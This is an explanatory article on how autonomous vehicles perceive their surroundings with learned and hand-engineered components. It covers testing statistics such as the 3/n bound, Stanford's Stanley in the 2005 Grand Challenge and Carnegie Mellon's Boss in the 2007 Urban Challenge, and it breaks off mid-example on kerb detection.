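# Learned and hand-engineered perception in safety-critical autonomous vehicles

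## What a perception module does and what it means to trust one

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes itself for some or all of a journey. To do that, it needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including where the road runs, what is on it, and what is moving and how fast. The perception module is the software that turns sensor readings into this description. Engineers can build a hand-engineered component by writing rules, geometry and thresholds that a colleague can read. Or they can build a learned component by choosing a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and using a training program to fit those numbers to recorded examples.

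Either kind of module can miss a real obstacle or raise a false alarm by reporting an obstacle where the space is free. Misses lead to collisions, while false alarms make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which is a nuisance on an empty street and dangerous with a truck close behind. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. An engineer can usually reduce misses by moving the threshold, but this increases false alarms, so it can't eliminate both.

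### One pedestrian, from sensor to planner

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, returns a cloud of 3D points, a few of them on the pedestrian's coat. The camera returns a grid of colour values. None of this raw data is labelled as a pedestrian.

To convert those numbers into positions in the world, the software needs a calibration, which is an estimate of each sensor's internal parameters and of its position and angle on the vehicle. If the lidar points one degree away from its assumed direction, an object 40 metres away appears about 70 centimetres to the side of its true position, which can be enough to confuse a person on the kerb with one in the lane. In hand-engineered calibration, a technician parks the car in front of targets at surveyed positions, calculates the calibration from the sensors'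 measurements of them, and stores the result. In data-driven calibration, a program searches for the values that make successive scans of the same wall line up, and it can keep searching while the car drives.

Detection comes next. A hand-engineered detector might fit a plane to the road and report every cluster of lidar points that rises more than 20 centimetres above it, whether the cluster is a pedestrian, a bollard or a drifting plastic bag. A learned detector is typically a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple weighted calculations. Engineers train it on images or point clouds in which people have drawn and labelled a box around each object. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the scientific advisory body of the United States, lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the causes of poor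 detectors.

A single detection locates a pedestrian at one moment. To determine whether the pedestrian is walking into the car's path, the system has to track them by linking detections over time. A hand-engineered tracker predicts each object's position a tenth of a second later, assuming constant speed, then matches the nearest new detection to that prediction and uses it to correct the estimate. A learned tracker replaces the matching rule or the constant-speed assumption with a model fitted to recorded traffic.

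Then the module assigns a class. A hand-written rule could be: taller than it is wide, narrower than a metre, slower than a running person, therefore a pedestrian. For camera images, engineers once had to choose the telling features themselves, and Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, give colour, edges, shape and texture as examples. A deep neural network learns its features from the images instead, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The list can be a trap. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a network that researchers trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes whose classes do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, that network has no correct answer available. (Many networks detect and classify in one pass, so the order of the steps varies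 between vehicles.)

Finally, the planner, which chooses the path and speed, receives a short list: one pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, half a metre into the lane, moving left at walking pace. It does not normally receive the picture, so it cannot distinguish a wrong entry from a right one unless the list also includes a reliable measure of uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

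Most real systems combine learned and hand-engineered components because different tasks need different kinds. Ferreira and colleagues point out that engineers can prevent a mobile robot in a factory from colliding with things by using one readable rule, which compares the braking distance with the distance to whatever the laser hits. This rule doesn't work well on a road, where a car that stopped for everything would be safe but nearly useless. An emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving car, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish between them. Ferreira and colleagues argue that identifying pedestrians in camera images requires a learned component, and that no other approach supplies this information.

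Learned and hand-engineered parts can also be mixed within a single step. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which engineers can use to discard some of a learned detector's false alarms. The rule takes little compute and anyone can read it. But if the detector draws one box around a worker and the ladder he is standing on, the rule may delete a real person. After a crash, then, "the perception failed" is too vague a diagnosis, because the network may have produced a bad score or a hand-written rule may have discarded a good one.

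### Why verification and validation are hard here

Engineers who build safety-critical systems distinguish verification, which means showing that a component meets its written specification, from validation, which means showing that the specification and the finished system are adequate for real use. A tester can verify that the factory robot stops whenever the distance measured by the laser falls below the braking distance. Validation includes checking whether the engineers calculated that braking distance for a dry floor when the floor is often oily.

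A learned pedestrian detector is hard to verify because there is no complete specification to verify it against. Salay and colleagues ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure with two legs would exclude a wheelchair user, a child crouching to tie a shoelace and a man carrying a mattress. They argue that people can define such everyday categories only partly by rules and also need examples. The training set therefore serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete. Success on the training set doesn't count as verification, because the training program adjusted the parameters to produce it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that perception cannot be fully verified because it cannot be fully specified.

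This difficulty comes from the task, so a hand-written pedestrian rule lacks a complete specification just as a network does. But a reviewer can read a rule such as "taller than it is wide" and predict which people it will miss. A modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and as Borg and colleagues note, source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to it. Formal proof covers only narrow properties and does not yet scale to large networks, so in practice engineers verify a learned component by testing it.

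Validation can miss flaws in a learned system when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Such a system would pass tests drawn from that source but fail on a dog in the snow.

To keep validation manageable, developers specify the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the system to work, called its operational design domain. A vehicle might drive only on motorways, by day, in clear weather. A person or a system then has to notice when fog comes in. If the vehicle uses a learned camera component for this, that check has errors of its own, according to the National Academies report. Conditions within the domain can also differ from the training data. For example, a detector trained on summer images may encounter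 people in heavy winter coats for the first time on a road well within the stated limits.

### Frozen components, adaptive components and the human monitor

"Can learned perception be trusted?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One kind of trust applies to a frozen component, whose parameters no longer change once engineers have tested it, so the classifier on the road is the same one they tested. Trusting it means accepting an estimate of how often it errs in its operational design domain and an argument that the vehicle can tolerate errors at that rate.

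An adaptive component keeps changing its own parameters while the vehicle operates. One example is a calibration program that continually corrects the angle of a lidar. Testers examined the component with its initial parameters, which have since changed. The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls static systems "learned" and those that adapt in operation "learning". Each new version of a learned system goes through assurance again. This is impossible for a learning system, so assurance has to cover the learning process, which may also make performance worse. The FAA treats the assurance of learning systems as a research topic.

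Whether a machine can replace the human monitor depends on the whole vehicle. During road tests, a trained operator usually sits behind the wheel, ready to take control; in a car with driver assistance, the customer has that job. Under conditional automation, the vehicle drives itself in certain conditions but may ask a person to step in, while under high automation it doesn't need that help within its conditions. The monitor may also work from a remote control room. Human monitoring depends on the person being able to intervene in time, and good automation can erode that ability. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who overestimate the system's intelligence, so they stop watching and their skills decline.

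The machine substitute is a runtime monitor, software that checks another component during operation and can trigger a safe response. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common arrangement. A main channel, mostly learned, proposes an action. A checker examines the proposal, and a selector either lets it through or switches to a fallback channel that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk state. The monitor can also miss errors and raise false alarms. With an excellent monitor, a modest classifier could be safe, though the vehicle would tend to stop often. But even an excellent classifier gains little if the monitor relies on the same camera, because fog that obscures the classifier's view also obscures the monitor's.

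Monitors are also hard to evaluate. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors then have to use the logs to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked. That reconstruction depends on a model of how everyone else on the road would have behaved.

### What a failure-free test proves

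Since so much rests on testing, it helps to know how much a perfect test result is worth. Let p be the probability of a failure on any one mile, and assume that p is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Testers drive n miles and nothing goes wrong. How large could p still be? A conventional answer takes the value of p at which so clean a run would have been a 5% fluke:

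(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand miles without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, of at most 3 failures per thousand miles, and a million support 3 per million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence here means a vehicle with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, a claim that would require Bayesian statistics and some belief about the rate from before the test.

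Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, its operators would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would have to drive more miles to show the same thing.

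The n must also be a count of the right events. Suppose a car covers a million miles and meets 3,000 pedestrians in its path without missing any. For missed pedestrians, n is the 3,000 encounters, not the million miles, so the bound is one in a thousand per encounter. Misses and false alarms also need separate counts. Salako and Muhammad show that failure records without the type of failure can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. If a test driver took over, the mile counts as failure-free only if an analysis shows that the car would not have failed on its own.

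Two conditions stand behind the formula. Future driving must resemble the test, and the system must not have changed since.

Evidence that a car is safe in one season can count for much less in another, even if the system is frozen. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car tested in autumn and winter and then assessed for spring and summer in the same city. Bad conditions are rarer in the new season, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe there. Even so, under the paper's deliberately cautious method, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace only about 120 from the new one.

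Software updates break the other condition, and on a strict reading each update resets n to zero. With hand-written code, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one function. Retraining doesn't allow this because, as Salay and colleagues point out, training can produce a different model even on the same data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats test data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably unusable for a reliability claim. Zhao and colleagues, however, suggest that if a simple safety subsystem without machine learning prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They offer this only as a first approximation, since a new network makes new mistakes that the subsystem has to catch.

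Every adjustment an adaptive component makes is a small, untested update. A million miles without an incident may be spread over thousands of parameter settings, with only a few minutes driven on the current one. Freezing the component only partly solves this problem, because a knock to the lidar bracket also changes the vehicle, and the frozen calibration will then be wrong until somebody notices.

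A more promising approach is to test the adjustment process directly and count disturbances instead of miles. Engineers can deliberately knock the sensor out of alignment, let the program recover, and measure the remaining error. They can also limit how far the program may move each value and test it at those limits. By the same arithmetic, if the program recovers from all 300 representative knocks, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% per knock. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million successful recoveries.

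## Stanley, 2005: an obstacle detector tuned by data and a camera that trained itself

In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave desert for driverless vehicles. The first race, on 13 March 2004, was 142 miles long and offered $1 million to the winner if it finished within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and none covered more than 5% of the course. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again on 8 October 2005. Five of the 23 starters finished. The fastest was Stanley, a diesel Volkswagen Touareg that a team led by Stanford University had equipped with sensors and computers. Stanley finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds.

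In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the car's software in enough detail to show which parts people wrote and which came from data. The car used an obstacle detector, whose thresholds the team had fitted to data before the race, and a camera module that kept relearning the colour of the road during the race.

The competition defined a narrow operational design domain. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 GPS points that marked out the course, with a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide and speed limits between 5 and 50 mph. The vehicles therefore did not have to choose a route, but they had to find drivable ground within the corridor and avoid obstacles. They did not have to deal with moving traffic either, because officials paused any robot that a faster one had caught, and the faster one drove round it as a stationary obstacle. DARPA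 staff followed each robot in a chase vehicle and could stop it by radio, but nobody could steer it remotely.

### The grid and the 15-centimetre test

Stanley carried five laser scanners on its roof, each tilted down at a slightly different angle. Each scanner swept a line across the ground ahead 75 times a second, taking 181 distance readings half a degree apart in each sweep. As the car moved forward, the software assembled successive lines into a 3D point cloud. To place each reading correctly, the software needed the car's pose (its position and orientation) at that instant. Another program estimated the pose 100 times a second from GPS, motion sensors and the wheels.

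The detector divided a top-down view of the ground into a grid and labeled each cell occupied, free, or unknown. A cell was occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold δ. It was free if it held at least one reading and no such pair, and unknown if it held no readings. The planner treated unknown cells as drivable so that the car would not swerve around puddles and other shiny surfaces.

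With δ set to 15 centimetres, this is a simple hand-engineered detector, and some of its mistakes are predictable. Thrun and colleagues note that Stanley's software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

The test also didn't work. On a reference set of labelled terrain, it reported 12.6% of the drivable ground as an obstacle. The cause was error in the estimate of the car's pose. The lasers pointed at ground up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of half a degree in pitch shifts a point's height by about 26 centimetres. Suppose one scanner measures a flat patch of road, the car's nose dips over a bump, and another scanner measures the same patch a moment later. If the pose estimate lags behind the dip, the two measurements can disagree by more than 15 centimetres, and the detector reports an obstacle on an empty road. Stavens and Thrun (2006), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness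 Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, put the resulting height errors at more than 50 centimetres in some cases. Thrun and colleagues show a phantom obstacle of this kind that was large enough to force the car off the road. Better pose equipment would have solved the problem, but it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the team decided against it.

### An error model and a driver's tracks

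The team found a solution by plotting the apparent height difference between pairs of points on flat ground against the time between the two measurements. The error grew with the time gap because two points measured almost together share almost the same pose error, which cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. Over a longer gap, the pose error has time to drift.

The engineers described the drift with a first-order Markov model, in which the error at each moment depends only on the error just before it plus some fresh noise. Under this model the height difference between two points follows a normal distribution, and its variance grows in proportion to the time between them:

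variance ∝ |k − m|

Here k and m are the times of the two measurements. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, doubles when the gap becomes four times as long. The detector then replaces the fixed test with a probabilistic one, which takes the gap into account and has a confidence threshold, α, alongside δ. A step of 20 centimetres between two points from nearly the same instant is good evidence of a rock. The same step between points measured a second apart could easily be drift. (The calculation is cheap. Each reading limits how high or low later readings in that cell can be without triggering the test, so the software only has to store the two most restrictive readings per cell.)

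This left several parameters to choose, including δ, α and the model's noise levels. The team fitted them to data, using a person's driving to label it. The driver took the car through the desert with instructions to stay on ground free of obstacles. The team labelled every cell the car crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle, at a distance set by hand from the usual width of that road. A program then changed one parameter at a time by a fixed step, reran the detector on the recorded data, and kept the change if the output matched the labels better. When no change helped, it halved the step, and it stopped once the step was very small.

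On separate test data, false alarms on the drivable ground fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, a factor of about 6,000. A detector that never reported an obstacle would have no false alarms, so the team also checked the roadside strips. The detector marked 22.6% of their area as obstacle before the change and 22.0% after.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from machine learning. The first figure comes from the plain 15-centimetre test, and the second from the error model and the tuning together. People found the pattern in the graph and wrote the formula, and tuning on data then set the numbers in it. Thrun and colleagues give no result for the error model with hand-picked values, or for the plain test with a fitted threshold.

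The 22% figure is also not a detection rate, because most of the roadside was flat desert that the labelling scheme counted as obstacle to save people from marking images by hand. A perfect detector would also have left most of it unmarked. Nobody counted the real rocks and posts, so the figures don't include a miss rate. It is also slightly odd that the roadside figure barely changed. If the plain test had raised false alarms as often on flat ground beside the road as on the road itself, removing them should have lowered the figure by about ten percentage points, but it fell by only 0.6. Either the false alarms were concentrated on the road, or the tuned detector marked roadside ground that the plain test had not marked.

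The team froze the software before the race, so the laser detector's fitted parameters did not change during it. Because the detector used those parameters in a readable formula, a reviewer could still work out why it had marked a particular cell.

### A camera that learned from the lasers

The lasers found obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough to avoid them at up to 25 mph. Based on the 2004 course, the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph to finish in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 35 mph takes roughly twice the distance it does from 25 mph. A colour camera could cover the extra distance, and its map often reached 70 metres.

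A fixed description of the road would soon have failed in the desert, because the surface changes from gravel to tarmac, the sun moves, and dust settles on the lens. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, instead used the laser map to give the camera system fresh examples of road during the drive. Engineers call this self-supervised learning because the training labels come from another sensor, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

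For each image, the software found a four-sided patch of ground, typically between 10 and 20 metres ahead, in which the laser detector had marked every cell as drivable. It used geometry to work out where this patch appeared in the camera image, and treated the pixels inside it as examples of drivable ground. It then looked for more ground of the same colour further away.

The software stored the colours as a mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a cloud of similar colours, described by its average red, green and blue values, the spread of its pixels around that average, and the number of pixels in it. The software needed several clouds because one road can contain pale gravel, dark gravel and shadow. With every new image, it summarised the laser-approved pixels in a few new clouds and looked for the stored cloud nearest to each. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which divides a colour difference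 by the spread, so the same difference counts for less where the colours vary a lot.

If a stored cloud was close enough, the software merged the two, weighting each average μ by its pixel count m:

new μ = (m₁μ₁ + m₂μ₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

If the stored cloud holds 9,000 pixels and the new one 1,000, the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new colour. This slow adaptation suits gradual changes in the light. If no stored cloud was close, the software added the new one immediately, which let it adapt quickly when the car moved onto a different surface. If the memory was full, it discarded the cloud with the lowest count to make room. After each update it also reduced every count by a fixed fraction, so that older data gradually had less influence.

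The software removed the sky from each image and marked a remaining pixel as drivable if its colour was close to one of the stored colour clouds. It kept only regions connected to the patch identified as drivable from laser data. At the qualifying event before the race, Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, and the camera module adapted in less than a second while still marking hay bales as obstacles.

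The team also tried a discriminative method, which learns to separate drivable from undrivable pixels by combining many simple rules, so it needs examples of both. Thrun and colleagues compared the two methods on data from the 2004 course. The table shows the percentage of drivable ground that each method recognised. The last row shows the percentage of false positives, meaning ground wrongly classified as drivable.

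| Distance ahead | Flat roads, discriminative | Flat roads, mixture | Mountain roads, discriminative | Mountain roads, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 93.25 | 90.46 | 80.43 | 88.32 |
| 20–35 m | 95.90 | 91.18 | 76.76 | 86.65 |
| 35–50 m | 94.63 | 87.97 | 70.83 | 80.11 |
| over 50 m | 87.13 | 69.42 | 52.68 | 54.89 |
| False positives, all distances | 3.44 | 3.70 | 0.50 | 2.60 |

Thrun and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, and overall it is. The discriminative method did better on flat roads, while the mixture recognised more of the road in the mountains. The last row matters most for safety, and it shows that the mixture made about five times as many errors as the discriminative method on mountain roads. The team still chose the mixture because it needs no examples of undrivable ground, and on an open lakebed there may be none to collect.

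### Speed, but not steering

While Stanley was still on the pavement, the camera module marked the grass ahead as undrivable, although the car could have driven on it. Colours often change on flat ground, and a car that steered around each change would be dangerous. The team therefore used the camera map only to set the speed, not to steer. If the camera found no drivable corridor out to 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient on their own.

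This arrangement limits the effect of an adaptive component, so nobody has to verify every state it might adapt into. Whatever the colour clouds contain, a false alarm can slow Stanley down but can't send it into a ditch. During the race the camera module slowed the car for 13.1% of the distance. The published figures don't separate real obstacles from harmless changes of colour, though the distinction hardly matters for this design.

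Using the camera only to control speed limits the harm from false alarms but leaves much of the harm from misses, because above 25 mph the car depends on the camera being right. If the camera module mistakes a tan boulder for tan road, Stanley doesn't slow down. At 38 mph, its top speed in the race, a laser warning at 22 metres leaves about 1.3 seconds to brake or swerve. The camera module can also pick up errors from the laser detector. If the detector approved a bad patch of ground, the module would learn the colour of that patch and classify similar ground as drivable.

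Stanley also carried two radar sensors as a second check at the same distances. They covered the ground ahead out to 200 metres and, in testing, were very good at finding large obstacles such as abandoned vehicles. Like the camera, all they could do was limit the speed to 25 mph. At the qualifying event, the radar's driver software repeatedly caused trouble and sometimes stalled the computer that received its data. The team decided that large obstacles were unlikely in the fast sections and that the camera would very probably see them, so it switched the radar off for the race, leaving only the adaptive camera to cover the ground beyond laser range. This was probably a reasonable bet for an empty desert track, but it was based more on knowledge of the track than on measurements of the camera module.

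Thrun and colleagues calculate that without the camera, Stanley would have had to stay at or below 25 mph throughout. It would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, some 11 minutes later than it did and "possibly behind" Carnegie Mellon University's robot Sandstorm. Dahlkamp and colleagues cite the logs as proof that the car could not have won without vision. Thrun and colleagues' more cautious claim is easier to defend, since nobody reran the race without the camera. The gain is modest because Stanley averaged only 19.1 mph, and DARPA's limits or tight bends determined its speed for 68.2% of the course.

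### Slowing down for rough ground

Steep or rugged ground slowed Stanley for another 18.1% of the course. The laser detector does not treat a rut a few centimetres deep as an obstacle, but hitting one at speed can damage the vehicle. During the race, an accelerometer measured vertical shock. When the shock exceeded a limit, the software reduced the speed, then let it rise again gradually with distance. The team fitted the shock limit and the rate of recovery to a person's driving on rugged ground. Stanley slowed only after hitting the first rut, but the method worked because ruts tend to come in groups.

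After the race, Stavens and Thrun built a replacement that predicts the shock from laser data, so that the car can slow down in time. The accelerometer supplies the training labels by recording the shock when the car drives over a patch that the lasers have already measured. Shock rises almost in proportion to speed, so the program divides shock by speed to get a roughness value that doesn't depend on how fast the car was going.

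The estimator compares pairs of laser points near the predicted path of each rear wheel. A large height difference counts as evidence of roughness. The program subtracts from this evidence if a long time passed between the two readings, if the points lie far apart, or if the car was rolling or pitching quickly at the time. It then adds up the strongest pieces of evidence, giving extra weight to the largest. The formula has 14 adjustable parameters. A search similar to the one for the laser detector set them so as to maximise

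true positive rate − 5 × false positive rate

The heavy weight on false positives makes sense because serious bumps were rare. Stavens and Thrun trained their estimator on miles 60 to 70 of the race and tested it on miles 70 to 80. The test stretch contained 13,325 shock events, of which 58 were severe enough to count. An estimator that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 130 false alarms, more than twice the number of severe events.

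Compared with the reactive controller, the new method reduced shock by up to half for the same completion time, but this result comes from calculations on recorded data, not a new drive. The training and test stretches were next to each other, and the same car covered both on the same morning. There were 58 severe events, so each one shifts the detection rate by almost two percentage points. Stavens and Thrun say that the method could also learn during a drive, but the version they tested learned offline, so it would have been another frozen component. Like the camera, it was meant to control only speed.

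### From one mile to 418

During development, a person in the driver's seat took over when necessary. The team counted each takeover as a catastrophic failure and tracked the average distance between failures, which rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, including one run of 200 miles. The team then suspended development, by which time Stanley had driven more than 1,200 miles autonomously.

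For a project that had been at one mile nine or ten months earlier this was a remarkable record. As evidence of reliability it is thin. By the 3/n rule, the 418 miles support an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

3/418 ≈ 0.0072 failures per mile, or one failure in about 140 miles

A car that failed at exactly this rate would have had about a 39% chance of finishing the 132-mile 2005 course. The tests therefore could not rule out that Stanley was more likely to fail than to finish.

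Even this bound is generous. It assumes that the miles were independent, but the 200-mile run covered the same ground repeatedly on a cyclic course. It also assumes that the car was the same in the tests and the race, but the decision to leave out the radar came later, at the qualifying event. Miles are also a poor measure of how much the detector had to do. Stanley used the laser map to estimate both edges of the road and stayed near the middle, because rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides. Thrun and colleagues point out that a car can avoid most desert obstacles this way without detecting them. Because of this excellent hand-written rule, hundreds of failure-free miles may include few occasions when missing an obstacle would have mattered.

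### Seventeen stalls

Stanley's perception failures during the race came from a routine part of the system, the stream of laser data. The stream stalled 17 times, nearly always between miles 22 and 35, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time. The readings then had the wrong time stamps.

Stanley's laser detector used those times in two ways. The software used them to look up the car's pose when it placed a point on the map, and the error model used them to estimate how far the pose could have drifted between two points. When the times were wrong, the software put points at the wrong height and allowed for the wrong amount of error, so phantom obstacles appeared on the map. In four cases Stanley swerved significantly to avoid them, once driving onto the bank at the side of the road and once veering across an open lakebed with no obstacles. One swerve took it 10.7 metres from the centre line.

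The fault here was in the timing of the detector's inputs, not in the formula or the fitted numbers, and the camera wasn't involved. The 0.002% false alarm rate applied to a detector whose inputs had the right times. Stanley had a health monitor that could restart crashed software and stalled sensors, but the car still swerved.

Thrun and colleagues stress that Stanley was never in danger, since the bank was drivable. It was also lucky that the stalls happened where they did. Near the end of the course, the track climbed through Beer Bottle Pass, where the team suspects driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places. The one late stall, at mile 120.66, had no visible effect on the driving.

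The phantom obstacles could turn the car off the road because they came from the frozen laser detector. A false alarm from the adaptive camera could only slow the car down. Freezing a component keeps its parameters constant, but its inputs can still fall outside the range the engineers assumed.

### Sandstorm, H1ghlander and the value of one race

Carnegie Mellon's robots, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, both completed the course. H1ghlander started first, and Stanley passed it at mile 101.5. Stanley's camera module had detected H1ghlander as an obstacle at 40 metres, about twice the range of the lasers.

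*High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes how Carnegie Mellon's Red Team prepared a route for its robot, Sandstorm, before the first race. An automated planner and a team of human experts used a map of about 50,000 square miles around the likely course to draw a safe route across the desert. In a sense, people did much of Sandstorm's perception in advance. Stanley's preparation in 2005 took about 20 seconds on a laptop, where a program smoothed DARPA's route and set speeds for the bends. Stanley's team gave the robot no other information about the terrain.

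A prepared route can spare a robot many hard decisions, but the robot still has to sense its surroundings. At Beer Bottle Pass, a bank of earth reached well into the official corridor, and Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues conclude that a robot that only followed the GPS points would probably not have got through. Detailed preparation had not been enough for Sandstorm in 2004 either, when no vehicle completed more than 5% of the course, although a robot can fail for many reasons unrelated to its map.

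The finishing order can't show whether learned perception beats careful preparation, because the teams differed in vehicles, sensors, software and testing as well as in their use of learning. Carnegie Mellon, for example, tested extensively. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2006) report more than 3,500 kilometres (about 2,200 miles) on desert trails in *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*. The 11-minute estimate for the camera is better evidence because it compares Stanley with itself, but it concerns only speed, not whether the camera made the car safer.

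A race also selects its winner from many entrants. If all 23 starters had had the 39% chance of finishing that Stanley's tests could not rule out, about nine would have been expected to finish, and one of those would have won. Adding the race to Stanley's record brings the total to 550 miles without a catastrophic failure, which improves the bound only to one failure in about 180 miles. The race did establish that a vehicle with a data-tuned detector and a camera module that kept changing could drive for almost seven hours with nobody at the wheel, on a course with no pedestrians and no traffic. Stanley could not deal with moving cars, and Thrun and colleagues name the static course as the most important limitation of the result.

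## The 2007 Urban Challenge: hand-written perception in city traffic

DARPA moved its third contest, the Urban Challenge, from empty desert to streets with traffic. On 3 November 2007, 11 driverless vehicles set off on the roads of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. To finish, each had to drive about 60 miles within six hours, obeying California's traffic rules as it kept to its lane, waited its turn at junctions, merged, passed stopped cars and parked. DARPA staff drove about 50 other cars around the course to create traffic.

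*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that 89 teams registered and six of the 11 finalists finished. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University had converted with General Motors and other companies, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. It was about 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes faster than Virginia Tech's Odin. Cornell's Skynet, MIT's Talos and the University of Pennsylvania's Ben also finished, with some human help.

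The streets were easier than those of a real city. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) notes that there were no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. There were no cyclists either, since the traffic consisted of the robots and DARPA's cars, so a perception module could treat anything that moved as a motor vehicle and nearly always be right.

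As in the desert, a DARPA driver in a chase car monitored each robot and could pause it by radio. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, list seven collisions and close calls between robots during the race, and DARPA paused vehicles in five of them. In one case Ben was changing lanes into a stopped robot, and the pause came in time to prevent a crash. Two of the seven ended in contact. (The 2008 paper on Boss counts only one collision. The joint study adds an earlier one between Talos and a car called Caroline.)

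### How Boss found other vehicles

Boss carried 17 sensors, mostly lidars and radars. Cameras provide richer data that are harder to interpret. The team preferred sensors that measure distance and speed directly, and it cites its own skills as one reason. *Obstacle Detection and Tracking for the Urban Challenge* (Darms, Rybski and colleagues, 2009) describes a tracker that fuses data from more than a dozen sensors into one model of the traffic.

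The tracker kept a list of object hypotheses, each a guess at the position and velocity of something near the vehicle. For a car approaching in the next lane, a radar measured distance and closing speed, while a lidar returned a row of points along the bumper. Each sensor had its own software module, which first got the predicted current positions of known objects from a central program called the fusion layer. The module then searched the new readings for features such as the edge of a car, and discarded false ones using rules specific to that sensor. The radar module, for example, used speed to distinguish moving vehicles from ground echoes.

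The fusion layer discarded features that were too far from a road or had no support in a map of recent laser readings. The module matched the remaining features to the predicted objects and proposed a description of each, as a box with a fixed length and width, or as a point if the data were too poor for a box. The software put the proposals from the different sensors to a vote. A Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, then updated the object's position and velocity. If no sensor observed an object for a certain time, the software deleted it.

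People chose all these checks and could have decided some of them differently. MIT's team did not use the road map to filter moving objects. Leonard, How and colleagues explain in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* that they also wanted to detect cars pulling out of driveways and jaywalking pedestrians.

Boss's software classified objects by their movement rather than their appearance, using two flags, "moving" and "observed moving". The first was on while the object's speed differed significantly from zero. The second came on after about 0.4 seconds of movement and went off only after the object had stood still for about 10 seconds. The software therefore still treated a car waiting at a stop line as traffic for a while, but could treat a parked car as a fixed obstacle. If one sensor's readings indicated movement and another's indicated none, the software classified the object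 as not moving.

These rules need little computation and are easy to read, but they leave out a lot. Urmson and colleagues concede that Boss had "a very primitive notion" of a vehicle, based only on when and where something moved, so it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

### Finding a kerb in a row of heights

Boss's kerb detector shows what a hand-written method could do with good laser data. It treated each lidar sweep as a row of ground heights and relied on the assumption that a road is fairly flat and changes height at its edge. The software first removed small isolated groups of points, then resampled the dense stretches to space the heights evenly.

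Next it applied the Haar wavelet, which is +1 over the first half of a window and −1 over the second half. Multiplying the heights by the wavelet and adding them up compares the two halves, so the result is a scaled measure of the average slope. Take four heights, in centimetres:

- level road: 0, 0, 0, 0. The halves average 0 and 0, a difference of 0.
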